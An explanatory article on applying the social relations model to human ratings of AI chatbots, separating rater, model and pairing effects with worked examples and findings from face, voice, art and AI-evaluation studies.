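# Separating rater, model and pairing effects in human evaluations of AI systems

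## How a rating of an AI system divides into rater, model and pairing effects

Developers and researchers usually find out what people think of an AI system by asking them to rate it. A rater talks to a chatbot, or reads some of its answers, and then rates how helpful, trustworthy or warm it seemed. In *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025), a study of social cues in chatbots' language, participants rated their agreement with statements such as "I believe that Agent Blue was trustworthy" on a seven-point scale. Evaluators commonly average these ratings and treat the average as a property of the system.

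A single rating depends on the rater as well as the system. Some people rate every chatbot highly, and some chatbots get high ratings from nearly everyone. Sometimes a particular person also rates a particular chatbot much higher or lower than those two tendencies would predict. Psychologists who study how people judge one another use the social relations model to separate these effects, and it can be applied to AI systems with a few changes.

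### Nine ratings, taken apart by hand

Suppose Ruth, Omar and Lena each talk to three chatbots, Alder, Birch and Cedar, and rate the warmth of each from 1 to 7. The names and numbers are invented.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Rater's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Omar | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Lena | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Model's average | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The nine ratings add up to 36, so the grand mean is 4. Ruth's average is 5, one point above the grand mean, so her rater effect is +1. Alder's average across the three raters is also 5, so its model effect is +1.

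Lena is a hard marker, with an average rating of 3 and so a rater effect of −1. Adding her rater effect and Alder's model effect of +1 to the grand mean of 4 gives a predicted rating of 4 − 1 + 1 = 4. Lena actually gives Alder a 5, so the pairing effect of Lena with Alder is +1.

Equal ratings can be made up of different effects. Ruth gives both Alder and Birch a 6. Her rating of Alder is what we would predict from her generosity and Alder's popularity (4 + 1 + 1). Birch is an average chatbot, so we would predict a 5, and the extra point is a pairing effect. Omar gives every chatbot the same rating, but his pairing effects are −1 with Alder and +1 with Cedar, because the other two raters, on average, rate Alder higher than Cedar.

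All of these numbers depend on which raters and models are in the table. *The Atomic Structure of Interpersonal Perception* (Kenny, 2020) makes this part of the definition of an effect by requiring researchers to state the class of people judging and the class of targets, such as music fans judging singers, before they compute it. Without Cedar, the grand mean rises to 4.5. Alder's model effect falls to +0.5 although its ratings haven't changed, and Omar's rater effect falls from 0 to −0.5, which makes him a slightly harsh rater instead of an average one.

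### The rating equation

The same arithmetic, with one term added, gives the equation that the rest of the analysis builds on:

> rating = mean + rater effect + model effect + pairing effect + error

In symbols, yᵢⱼₖ = μ + rᵢ + mⱼ + pᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼₖ, where i is the rater, j is the model and k is the occasion, since a rater may judge the same model more than once.

- The mean (μ) is the average of all ratings by all raters of all models.
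- The rater effect (rᵢ) is how far a person's ratings of all models lie above or below the average rater's. Psychologists call it the perceiver effect.
- The model effect (mⱼ) is how far a model's ratings from all raters lie above or below the average model's. Psychologists call it the target effect.
- The pairing effect (pᵢⱼ) is what is left of a person's stable view of one model after subtracting the mean, the rater effect and the model effect. Psychologists call it the relationship effect.
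- Error (eᵢⱼₖ) is the part of the rating that would change if the same person judged the same model again.

Many statements of the equation leave out the last term, error. The version in *Maximum likelihood estimation of a social relations structural equation model*, for example, has only a mean, a perceiver effect, a target effect and a relationship effect. The relationship term then includes the error. With a single rating per pair, the two can't be separated, because a lasting affinity and a passing mood look the same in the data. Back and Kenny, in *The Social Relations Model*, therefore require at least two observations of each pair to separate them. Lena's extra point for Alder could reflect real affinity or a good mood that afternoon, and the nine ratings aren't enough to tell which.

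Most chatbots generate text partly at random, so the same question can get a warmer answer on Tuesday than on Monday. If Lena's rating changes as a result, that change is error by the definition above, even though it comes from the model rather than from her mood.

### What a variance share is

Researchers mostly want to know how much each kind of effect matters overall, rather than the pairing effect between one person and one chatbot. They measure this by how much the effects of each kind vary. A source's variance share is the fraction of all variation in ratings that comes from that source.

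If raters agree that some chatbots are warm and others cold, the chatbots' averages spread out, and the model share is large. Agreement among raters therefore shows up as variability among the targets, which Kenny concedes is confusing. If everybody finds all the chatbots equally warm, the model share is zero, however warm they are. So a small model share is not a criticism of the models, and may just mean that the evaluator picked similar ones.

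The squared distances of the nine ratings from their mean of 4 add up to 18. The rater, model and pairing effects each account for 6, or a third of the total, but a third overstates the rater and model shares. Ruth's +1, for example, is based on her ratings of only three chatbots. Part of it may be a special liking for these three, which would have averaged out over a longer list.

Kenny's *Mathematics of the SRM* corrects for this by estimating what the variance would be if each person had judged an unlimited number of targets. The three rater effects (+1, 0 and −1) have a sum of squares of 2, which is divided by 2, as is usual for three numbers, to give a variance of 1. By the corresponding rule, the variance of the pairing effects is 6 divided by 4, or 1.5. A third of that 1.5 is included in the variance of any average over three chatbots, so the corrected rater variance is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.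 The model variance is also 0.5 after the same correction. The shares are then 20% for raters, 20% for models and 60% for pairing effect and error together, rather than a third each.

Kenny gives an example with six people who all rate one another. The uncorrected variance of the actor effects (the rater effects, in the terms used here) is 1.772. It rises to 1.894 when he treats the same data as coming from groups of five, and to 2.112 for groups of four. The corrected variance is 1.306 in all three cases. Without the correction, raters would seem to differ more in how picky or generous they are in a study with few models than in a study with many, purely because of the number of models.

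Authors also differ on whether the total variance they divide by includes error. Kenny (2024), in *Glossary*, defines total variance as perceiver plus target plus relationship variance, without error, whereas the table of typical results in Back and Kenny mostly includes error as a separate component. If half of the 1.5 in the example were error, the rater share would be 20% of the total with error included but 29% without it. Here a variance share means a share of all variation, including error. Comparing published figures requires knowing which definition each one uses.

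### A model built for people who rate each other

The psychologists David Kenny and Larry La Voie developed the social relations model in the late 1970s for groups in which everyone judges everyone else. Locke (2016), in *Social Relations Model*, gives the example of a work team of four. If A trusts B, this may be because everyone in the team trusts everyone, because A is a trusting person, because B is widely trusted, or because A trusts B in particular. To tell these explanations apart, one has to know whom else A trusts and who else trusts B.

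The standard way to separate these effects is the round-robin design, in which each member of a group rates every other member. The diagonal of the resulting table is empty because people don't rate themselves, and ordinary analysis of variance does not allow for that gap. In *Round robin analysis of variance*, Warner (1980) published a BASIC program for microcomputers that allows for it. Researchers have since applied this statistical model to juries, therapy groups, sports teams and prison inmates. Back and Kenny also list studies of dogs, mice and countries, so the model has already been used with non-human targets.

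Because everyone in a round robin is both judge and judged, the model also contains two correlations. Generalized reciprocity is the correlation between a person's perceiver effect and target effect, or whether people who like others in general are also liked in general. Dyadic reciprocity is the correlation between the two relationship effects within a pair, or whether James especially likes John if John especially likes James. Kenny describes how he and William Nasby, in 1980, looked through the existing evidence that liking is mutual and found surprisingly little. Earlier work had mixed the two correlations together. Once they split the ratings into components, the correlation within pairs was substantial, while the correlation between liking others and being liked averaged close to zero.

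### What changes when the target is an AI

In an ordinary evaluation, chatbots do not rate their users, so neither kind of reciprocity can be estimated. Researchers could collect ratings from the chatbots too. In *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026), language models filled in a five-item scale about twelve invented people. But the models were prompted with written profiles, and a chatbot's score for a profile is not obviously the counterpart of a user's feelings about a conversation.

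An AI evaluation in which people rate models has a one-sided design. Psychologists use a two-sided relative, the block design, in which a group splits into two halves and each person rates everyone in the other half. Speed dating is the usual example. An AI evaluation has only one of the two blocks, the one where people rate models. *The Social-Relations Model for Asymmetric-Block-Design Data*, a tutorial for data from two different categories of people, estimates the effects with mixed-effects models, a general-purpose statistical method. The one-sided case is simpler still, because there is no empty diagonal and nobody appears in both a row and a column. Some studies of people are also one-sided. In *Individual differences in dissimilation*, Carlson, Elsaadawy and colleagues (2023) had 355 participants rate 30 strangers each in one study and 303 participants rate 90 each in another.

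Kenny describes the statistical model as a two-way random-effects model, which means that it treats both the judges and the judged as samples from a larger population, and the focus is on the spread of their effects rather than on any individual's effect. This assumption is reasonable for raters but fits AI systems less well. Chatbots come from a small number of companies, many are closely related, and the people running an evaluation usually care how a particular chatbot did. An AI study therefore has to report the individual model effects as well as the variance shares.

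Chatbots also have a large practical advantage over people as subjects of ratings. A person can sit through only so many first meetings, and the twentieth will differ somewhat from the first. A fixed version of a chatbot can hold thousands of separate conversations with no memory of the others, so every rater can judge an exact copy. As long as the developer doesn't change that version, researchers can estimate a model effect far more precisely than the reputation of any member of a six-person group. Adding raters helps much less with pairing effects. Ten thousand more raters would greatly improve the estimate of Alder's model effect but provide almost no evidence about whether Lena's fondness for Alder is real, which depends on how often Lena herself judges it.

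### Two routes to a pairing effect

Identical copies of a chatbot behave differently with different users because their answers depend on what the user writes and, for some chatbots, on notes from earlier conversations with that user. A pairing effect can arise in two ways. Alder may be warmer towards Lena than towards Ruth, perhaps because Lena writes to it about her day while Ruth sends it spreadsheets. Or Alder may behave the same way with both, but Lena finds it kind and Ruth finds it gushing.

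Both routes have counterparts in research on people. In his 1991 general model of why judges agree, Kenny pointed to neglected quantities that included how much of the same behaviour the judges had seen and how similar their "meaning systems" were, that is, whether the same act meant the same thing to them. Park, DeKay and Kraus provide evidence for the second. They argued that people form a picture of someone around whatever they take to be central to that person, and that different observers form different pictures of the same person.

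When people rate other people, their disagreement seems to come more from how they judge behaviour than from which behaviour they saw. In *Interpersonal Perception*, Kenny (2022) calls it surprising how little agreement depends on whether two observers saw the same behaviour. The later version of his theory (Kenny, 2021) offers an explanation. Each observer sees a sample of a target's acts, and as the samples grow, chance differences between them average out. The remaining disagreement comes from the observers' differing opinions.

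That conclusion may not hold for chatbots. Averaging works if two observers see samples of much the same behavior. If a chatbot is consistently gentler with a user who confides in it than with one who gives it orders, more conversation will not average out the difference and may well increase it. Chatbots could plausibly adapt to their users more than people adapt to their company, because they respond to the user's own words and developers may deliberately tune them to individual users.

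The two routes can be separated, at least in principle. Carlson and colleagues chose strangers as targets partly to rule out a rater drawing a special response from the person being rated. The equivalent for AI is to show every rater the same saved conversations. Any stable pairing effect must then come from judgment, whereas in live conversation it could come from either route. Which route has the larger effect matters to developers because they can change how a chatbot adapts to its users but can do little about users' tastes, except perhaps by offering a choice of chatbots.

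### The question each effect answers

Most evaluations are designed to find out which model is better on average, which is what the model effect shows. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), participants felt closer to a chatbot with maximal warmth than to one with minimal warmth (an estimated difference of 0.76). The estimated difference between maximal and minimal competence was 0.41. Both figures are differences between model effects, averaged over all participants, so they don't show whether some participants would have preferred the cold chatbot.

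The rater effect reflects how easy a person is to please. It raises or lowers all of that person's ratings equally, so it doesn't change which chatbot they prefer. But it badly distorts comparisons between models when different people rate different models. If only Ruth had rated Cedar and only Lena had rated Birch, Cedar would have won by 3 to 2, although the three raters together put Birch a full point ahead.

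A high rater effect doesn't necessarily mean that the rater likes AI. Kenny reports that people tend to see dogs much as they see other people, so someone who rates every chatbot generously may rate other things generously too. To find out, an evaluator would need to have the same people rate something other than AI systems.

Studies of a single chatbot cannot isolate the rater effect. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), six traits and attitudes, including the desire to connect socially and the belief that AI has agency, explained 35% of the variation in how human the chatbot seemed. People who scored high on these traits and attitudes may see all chatbots as more human, or they may see only this one that way.

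Pairing effects help determine which model suits whom, and therefore whether different people should get different chatbots. A large pairing share is necessary for such matching to help, but not sufficient. In the table above, the pairing effect and error together make up 60% of the variance, yet all three people rate Alder first or tied for first. Even if none of that 60% were error, matching people to chatbots would be no better for them than giving everyone Alder. Matching helps only if someone's particular liking for another chatbot is strong enough to overcome Alder's lead in the model effects.

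## How large these effects are when people judge people, faces and voices

Psychologists have measured these shares for decades, first in groups of people who rate one another and later with photographs and voice recordings. In these studies the person judged takes the place of the model, so the model share is called the target share. The pairing share is usually large. Kenny puts it at 42% for ratings of personality traits and 57% for liking, though his total leaves out error, so both figures may be somewhat high by the definition used here. The pairing share can be large even where one might expect a group to agree. When Kenny and Benjamin Meagher asked active church members how far they saw each fellow member as a spiritual model, target effects accounted for 27% of the variance and pairing effects for 60%.

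Pairing effects may be less lasting than the word "relationship" suggests. Kenny counts whatever correlates across two measures or two occasions as pairing variance, but answers to two questions asked in one sitting can correlate because of a passing mood. In three studies that followed people from first sight to about ten minutes of interaction, the average stability of pairing effects was 0.27. Among people who met for an hour on four days in a row, day-to-day stability was 0.76 for pairing effects and 0.98 for target effects. Among people who knew each other fairly well, the stability of pairing effects was 0.28 over nearly six months. Some of this instability must be real change in how people get on. Still, a pairing effect measured after one short meeting is weak evidence of what the same person will think later.

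### Shares for different traits in faces

When people rate photographs, every rater sees exactly the same thing. *The Unique Contributions of Perceiver and Target Characteristics in Person Perception* (Hehman, Sutherland and colleagues, 2017) pooled about 700,000 ratings of some 3,000 faces by nearly 7,000 participants. The faces included politicians, baseball players, mugshots and computer-generated images. Each participant rated faces on a single trait, from 1 to 7.

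The shares varied enormously from trait to trait. Raters accounted for between 1.8% and 36.8% of the variance, and targets for between 6.2% and 70.6%. Creativity had both the largest rater share and the smallest target share. People agreed much more about how youthful a face looked, or how typical it was of its race or gender. Hehman and colleagues also grouped 20 of the traits into three broad dimensions:

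| Dimension | Rater | Target | Pairing and error together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness (includes warm, friendly, caring) | 19.5% | 23.4% | 57.1% |
| Dominance (includes competent, intelligent) | 21.0% | 13.1% | 65.9% |
| Youthful attractiveness | 27.9% | 16.5% | 55.6% |

The results for warmth alone are similar to those in the first row. In *The complexity of relations between dimensions of social perception* (Judd, Garcia-Marques and Yzerbyt, 2019), 68 people rated 50 photographs. Raters accounted for 20% of the variance in warmth and targets for 24%. For intelligence, the figures were 12% and 20%.

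Most participants in the pooled data rated each face only once, so Hehman and colleagues recruited another 211 people to rate 50 faces twice each to separate pairing effects from error. The pairing share was 32.1% for trustworthiness, 34.1% for youthful attractiveness and 39.5% for dominance, but their discussion gives the range as 23% to 38%, so the exact figures are a little uncertain. For youthful attractiveness, the target share was 31.6% and the error share was 21.1%, which leaves about 13% for raters. More than half of what single ratings would have left as noise for youthful attractiveness therefore reflected personal views that were consistent, at least for as long as the task lasted.

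### The beholder index

The psychologist Hönekopp proposed a way in 2006 to express how far beauty is in the eye of the beholder. His beholder index is the proportion of stable taste that is private. It leaves out error and compares the pairing variance with the target variance:

> b₁ = pairing variance / (pairing variance + target variance)

An index of 0 means that all stable differences in the ratings are shared, and 1 means that they are all private. The formula ignores the rater effect, on the assumption that some people simply use higher numbers than others. But a person who gives every face a 2 may really find them all unattractive. A second version therefore counts the rater effect as private taste:

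> b₂ = (pairing variance + rater variance) / (pairing variance + rater variance + target variance)

Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, used both versions to compare abstract art with faces. They asked 95 women to rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 male faces, and to do so again a week later. Half of the women rated by their own taste, with these results:

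| | Rater | Target | Pairing | Error | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract art | 13.2% | 15.9% | 46.5% | 22.6% | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Faces | 9.9% | 44.7% | 25.7% | 18.2% | 0.36 | 0.44 |

Differences between the two sessions account for the small remainder. Private taste made up about three quarters of stable taste in abstract art, compared with a little over a third of stable taste in faces.

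The other half of the women rated the same images the way they thought other people would. For faces, b₁ fell from 0.36 to 0.27, so the women seem to have shared a standard they could use. For art, b₁ fell only from 0.74 to 0.68 and the error share rose from 23% to 31%, so asking about other people's taste mostly made the ratings noisier. The same raters may likewise produce different shares when asked "how good is this answer?" than when asked "how much do you like it?"

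Private taste is easy to overlook because researchers often report agreement as Cronbach's alpha. Used this way, alpha measures the reliability of the average over all raters, and it rises as raters are added even if they agree with each other no more than before. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* (Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie, 2018) repeats an example from Hönekopp in which 80 raters whose ratings correlate at only 0.10 produce an alpha of 0.90.

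Real ratings can also combine a high alpha with mostly private taste. In *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024) had 62 listeners rate, over two sessions, how much they liked recordings of 22 classically trained singers singing and speaking in five styles. Alpha was at least 0.90 in every style, yet between 59% and 75% of stable taste was private by the first version of the index. Similarly, a high alpha for chatbot ratings would show that a new panel of the same size would produce much the same averages, but not that the panel's members agree with one another.

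### Visible and inferred qualities

People agree more about what they can see or hear directly than about what they have to infer. Kramer and colleagues had students rate 200 faces twice, with ten students for each question. For unfamiliar faces, the shared part of stable judgment (1 minus b₁) was 82% for age, 79% for gender, 69% for attractiveness, 59% for trustworthiness and 45% for dominance. It was 18% when students rated how much each face resembled their own mother or father, a question on which raters have no reason to agree. With so few raters per question, small differences between these figures don't mean much, but the overall order is as expected.

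Voices show a similar pattern. In the first experiment in *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* (Lavan and Sutherland, 2024), participants heard 84 people say the first two words of a German greeting and rated each recording twice on one characteristic. Shared judgment was larger than private judgment for gender, age and health, and about equal to it for trustworthiness, friendliness and competence. Ratings of voices also contained more error than ratings of faces. This remained true for nearly every characteristic in a second experiment, which took the voices and faces from the same video clips.

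If chatbots follow this pattern, the model share should be larger for ratings of how formal an answer is than for ratings of how trustworthy the chatbot seems. This is a guess by analogy, but evaluators could test it by adding just one or two such questions to a study.

### What a rater effect consists of

Rater effects typically account for 20% to 30% of the variation when people judge one another's personalities, whether or not they know each other well, according to Rau, Lawless DesJardins and colleagues (2021), in *Perceiver Effects in First Impressions Reflect Generalized Stereotypes*. They divide the effect into three parts:

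- Positivity is a tendency to see the good in everyone.
- Acquiescence is a preference for the upper part of the rating scale, whatever the question.
- The trait-specific part is a tendency to see everyone as, say, outgoing in particular. It matters most for visible and fairly neutral traits, and is often negligible for traits such as agreeableness.

Ratings of warmth alone can't separate positivity from acquiescence. A rater who gives every chatbot a 6 for warmth may view them all favorably or may tend to give high ratings whatever the question. If the same rater also gives them all a 6 for coldness, acquiescence is the better explanation. Rau and colleagues therefore recommend asking about both desirable and undesirable qualities.

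Response style probably doesn't explain all of the rater effect. Hehman and colleagues cite a finding by Hönekopp that people who rated a set of faces as more attractive also looked at them for longer, which is hard to explain by a preference for high numbers. The rater effect is also larger when raters have less information. In the pooled face data, it accounted for 26.2% of the variance for computer-generated faces with neutral expressions and 17.1% for those with the strongest expressions.

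The models available for AI evaluation keep changing, so it matters how far a rater's generosity carries over to new targets. In earlier estimates collected by Rau and colleagues, rater effects correlated at about 0.7 to 0.8 when people rated the same group again, a few minutes to a year later. When the targets changed, the correlations were between 0.34 and 0.55. The lowest figure comes from baseball fans who rated how much they liked supporters of their own team and of the opposing team.

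Rau and colleagues ran two studies that, unlike those, combined new groups with face-to-face meetings and a correction for acquiescence. In one, 146 students discussed a moral dilemma with a group of strangers, then another dilemma with different strangers two to four weeks later. In the other, 295 people did up to four tasks in a single meeting, with a new group for each task. Positivity and acquiescence were quite consistent from group to group, and the trait-specific part was less so. It seems reasonable to expect that people who rate this year's chatbots generously will tend to rate next year's generously too, though the consistency will be far from perfect.

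### Correlations that change sign

Evaluators often ask whether chatbots that seem warm also seem competent. The answer can depend on whether they compare raters or chatbots. Suppose Ruth and Lena rate Alder and Birch on both qualities (the numbers are again invented):

| | Alder: warmth | Alder: competence | Birch: warmth | Birch: competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 7 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Lena | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

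Ruth gives an average rating of 6 for both qualities and Lena gives an average of 4, so the correlation across raters is positive. Alder receives an average of 6 for warmth and 4 for competence, while Birch receives 4 for warmth and 6 for competence, so the correlation across chatbots is negative. If we ignore who gave each rating and which chatbot received it, the correlation across the four pairs of ratings is zero.

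Judd and colleagues found this pattern with faces. In their first study, participants rated all 50 faces on one quality, either warmth or intelligence, before rating them on the other. The two ratings were positively related at every level. Raters who gave higher warmth ratings also gave higher intelligence ratings, and faces that were rated warmer on average were also rated more intelligent. In the second study, 33 new participants rated each face on both qualities before seeing the next, and the pooled relation nearly disappeared. Raters who gave higher intelligence ratings on average still gave higher warmth ratings (a slope of 1.03), but faces that received higher intelligence ratings on average now received lower warmth ratings (a slope of −0.38).

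Judd and colleagues explain the difference by what participants were comparing. Someone who rates many faces on one quality at a time compares each face with the others, so a generally appealing face scores well on both warmth and intelligence. Someone who gives both ratings at once may instead ask whether the face is more warm or more intelligent, and trade one off against the other. Neither format affects how generous a rater is, so the correlation across raters stays positive. The second study was small and used a separate sample, so the size of the reversal is uncertain. But most questionnaires about chatbots use the second format, with all the scales on one page, and this layout could be partly responsible for any trade-off they show between warmth and competence.

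Two judgments can have strongly correlated pairing effects even when their target effects are only weakly correlated. Kenny describes a study by Bernadette Park and Cheryl Flink in which people who seemed outgoing to the group were also widely liked, with a correlation of 0.75 between target effects. For a second group of traits, which included honesty, conscientiousness and intelligence, the correlation with being widely liked was only 0.26. But people who especially liked someone also tended to see that person as especially honest and conscientious, with a correlation of 0.80 between pairing effects.

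### How far the numbers carry over

These shares depend on which targets the researchers chose. If the targets are similar, the target share will be small regardless of who the raters are. Leder and colleagues ran preliminary studies to find artworks and faces that varied widely in appeal, because a uniform set would have exaggerated the share due to private taste.

Their own figures show how large the effect could be. The target variance for faces was 1.179 and the pairing variance 0.677, in squared points on the seven-point scale. Suppose they had picked faces that differed only half as much in general attractiveness, and nothing else had changed. Variance is proportional to the square of the spread, so the target variance would drop to a quarter of its value, 0.295. The target share would fall from 45% to 17%, and the pairing share would rise from 26% to 39%. The beholder index would rise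 from 0.36 to 0.70, almost as high as for abstract art, even though the raters' tastes were the same.

The choice of faces probably helps explain why published figures for the same trait differ so much. *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* (Albohn, Uddenberg and Todorov, 2022) reports ratings of 120 faces with neutral expressions from one research database. The target share was about 60% for masculinity and femininity but under 4% for trustworthiness, where the pairing share was around 20%. For trustworthiness, the shared part of stable judgment was therefore about a sixth at most, compared with the 59% that Kramer and colleagues found for unfamiliar faces. Kramer's photographs came from the internet and included smiling people. Smiles strongly affect how trustworthy a face looks, so raters have less to agree about when none of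 the faces are smiling. The two studies also used different raters, so the photographs may not account for the whole gap.

Lavan and Sutherland saw a similar change between their two experiments. The target share for age fell for both voices and faces when they went from people aged roughly 20 to 60 to people who looked 20 to 40. The second experiment also replaced studio greetings with natural speech from interviews, in which each person said something different. Listeners had more to react to and reacted to different things, and the pairing share for voices rose for every characteristic. Chatbot conversations vary much more than either kind of recording, so they may produce larger pairing effects.

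An evaluator who compares five leading chatbots, all polite and fluent, should therefore expect a smaller model share than one who adds a crude chatbot from several years ago. Neither share is more correct. Similarly, the 22 singers in the study by Bruder and colleagues were all highly trained, which may partly explain why shared taste was so limited.

In the face and voice studies, every rater saw or heard the same thing, so their pairing shares are a better guide to ratings of saved chatbot conversations than to ratings of live ones.

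If the rating scales match, it is safer to compare the variances themselves than the shares. In the study by Leder and colleagues, the pairing effects had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points for abstract art and 0.8 for faces. The women's private tastes therefore differed more for art, and the higher beholder index was not just a result of the paintings being closer together in general appeal. Readers can't make this check if an evaluator publishes only percentages for a set of chatbots.

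## How large they are when people judge AI systems

The rater share is the only one of the three with a direct estimate for text that people believe an AI may have written. In two experiments with advice from humans and an AI, raters accounted for 18% to 32% of the variance, about as much as when people judge one another's personalities. Estimates of the model share range from about 1% to nearly half, depending on which systems and raters the researchers chose. There is still no estimate of the pairing share, because studies either test a single model, have each person judge each model once, or don't report the variance needed to calculate it.

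### Quality

*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) reports the two experiments with advice. The 100 texts advised a friend whose relationship might be ending. People wrote half of them, and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, wrote the rest. Each participant read five randomly chosen texts and rated, from 1 to 5, how satisfied they would be with the advice and how much the author seemed to show each of three kinds of empathy. The researchers told some participants that humans had written all the texts and others that an AI had, regardless of the true source. In the first experiment, a third group was told nothing about the source.

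For overall quality, raters accounted for 28.6% of the variance in the first experiment (641 people) and 25.5% in the second (500 people). Texts accounted for 19.1% and 18.1%. The remaining half or so includes both error and individual raters' preferences for particular texts, which can't be separated because nobody rated the same text twice.

The text share doesn't measure differences between AI models, because all 50 AI texts came from one model. It also excludes the average gap between human and AI advice, which the analysis handles separately. In the second experiment, GPT-4's advice averaged 4.05 for quality and human advice averaged 3.46. This gap corresponds to about 7% of the variance, and the smaller gap in the first experiment to about 4%. These figures are the closest the study comes to a model share, but they compare one model with a group of people, not with another model.

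Mistaking differences between texts for differences between models can make identical models appear to differ. Suppose an evaluator enters the same chatbot under ten names and shows raters one text from each. If the chatbot's texts vary as much as the ones in this study, the ten entries will appear to account for about 18% of the variance. With 50 texts per entry, that spurious share falls below half a percent.

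The data might still allow a rough estimate of the pairing effect. Participants typically saw two or three texts from each source, so one could check whether some people consistently liked GPT-4's advice more than others did. Festor and colleagues instead modelled each rater as having a single level of generosity, which assumes that everyone favours GPT-4 by the same amount.

Studies commonly attribute differences in ratings to the rater and the text, with no term for the model. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) uses a statistical model with one effect for the annotator and one for the dialogue. A much larger study, *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), analysed 252 raters' judgments of 1,340 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. Which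 rater gave the rating and which conversation they had read together explained 59% of the variance in whether they called it safe, unsafe or unsure. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this only to 60%, presumably because these characteristics mostly explain differences already assigned to individual raters and conversations.

Homan and colleagues don't divide the 59% between raters and conversations, and they can't estimate a model share because they studied a single chatbot. Thirteen raters took part in both of the first two phases, which covered the same 990 conversations, so some may have happened to judge the same conversation twice. Any such repeats could help separate a rater's lasting view of a conversation from error.

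### Two panels, two model shares

A proper model share requires many outputs from many models. SummEval, a dataset from 2021, has both. It contains summaries of 100 news articles by each of 16 automatic systems, and three experts and five crowdworkers scored every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, calculated how much of the variance in each panel's average scores depends on which system wrote the summary:

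| | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 30% | 34% | 24% | 18% |
| Crowdworkers | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

With 16 systems and 1,600 summaries, chance alone would produce a share of about 0.9%. The crowdworkers' scores therefore contain no detectable model effect, even though the crowdworkers read the same summaries and had the same instructions as the experts.

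Raters can agree about texts without agreeing that any model is better than another. The crowdworkers agreed with each other quite well, which suggests they weren't clicking at random. One crowdworker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, and Narayanan puts the reliability of the panel's average at 0.83. The source article accounted for 11% to 16% of the variance in that average. Subtracting that share from 0.83 leaves about two-thirds of the variance, which must come from differences between individual summaries that the crowdworkers agreed on but that cancelled out across each system's 100 summaries.

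The experts' figures probably overstate the model share of an ordinary rating. They describe averages over three people, and averaging removes some of the error. Narayanan's reliability figures imply that the system would explain roughly 11% to 32% of the variance in a single expert's scores. The experts also rated in two rounds and could see each other's first scores during the second. Between the rounds, their agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The model share would likely have been smaller if they had not seen each other's scores.

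The panels differed in procedure as well as expertise, so it isn't clear why their results differ so much. Narayanan doesn't claim that either panel is right, but the comparison shows that a model share depends on the raters as well as the models. The rater and pairing shares are unknown for both panels because the analysis uses only their average scores.

### Majorities without agreement

Creative writing is a harder case because readers may reasonably want different things from a story. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students each read 60 pairs of short stories and chose the better story in each. Two-thirds of the pairs compared GPT-5, at one of two levels of reasoning effort, with the older GPT-4o. The rest compared DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before it answers, with DeepSeek-V3.

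Agreement between the readers was close to zero, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07, yet GPT-5 won 60% of the overall votes at one level of effort and 63% at the other. Its share reached 71% on single qualities, such as how much emotion a story provoked.

These results are compatible because a majority shows which model readers prefer overall, while alpha measures how much they agree on individual pairs beyond what the overall split of votes would produce by chance. Suppose every reader has a 70% chance of choosing GPT-5's story in any pair. Two readers will then agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). That is also the agreement expected by chance from a 70/30 split, so alpha is about zero. Alpha would be high only if readers agreed on which pairs were the exceptions, where GPT-4o wrote the better story. At the first level of effort, GPT-5 received 84 of the 140 overall votes and alpha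 was −0.003.

A low alpha therefore doesn't rule out a model effect, but the evidence for one is modest because there were only seven readers. Of the 18 comparisons (three match-ups on six questions), 11 were statistically significant in the main analysis. Only five remained significant in an analysis that allowed for the possibility that another seven readers might have voted differently.

The seven readers also differed in which kind of model they favoured. The share of pairs in which they chose the reasoning model's story ranged from 37% to 80%. If they had all shared the same preferences, chance would typically have produced a spread of about 17 percentage points, rather than 43. A rater effect can't explain this spread, because a reader's generosity doesn't change which story they prefer. When a reader consistently favours one model, their pairing effects differ between models.

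The story study is one of the better sources of evidence that pairing effects exist for AI systems. Each reader judged 20 pairs per match-up, and different stories by the same model can serve as repeats when the question is about the model. The statistical analysis includes a term for each reader's lean toward one model, but the published results omit its size and give only the preference rates and their margins of error. The 20 premises were the same in every match-up, so a reader's lean could partly reflect a taste for how one model handles that kind of premise.

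### Warmth and empathy

Festor and colleagues asked whether the author seemed to detect the friend's emotional state (cognitive empathy), to have similar emotions or experiences (emotional empathy), and to be motivated to engage with empathy (motivational empathy).

| | Raters, first experiment | Raters, second experiment | Texts, first experiment | Texts, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
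| Cognitive | 27.3% | 18.1% | 21.5% | 11.4% |
| Emotional | 32.2% | 31.0% | 18.8% | 10.9% |
| Motivational | 29.2% | 27.3% | 21.1% | 8.4% |

Raters mattered most for emotional empathy in both experiments. A page of advice contains few clues to what its author has felt, so this fits the pattern for faces and voices, where people agree less about what they have to infer. The second experiment largely repeated the first with clearer labels, yet its text shares were between two-fifths and three-fifths lower. Differences of a few points between such shares are therefore not worth interpreting.

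People with a more positive attitude to AI gave higher ratings on all four questions, but the rater effect may not reflect a liking for AI. Humans wrote half the texts, and many participants believed that humans had written all of them. The analysis estimates a single effect of attitude across all texts and labels, so it can't show whether these people were generous to AI in particular.

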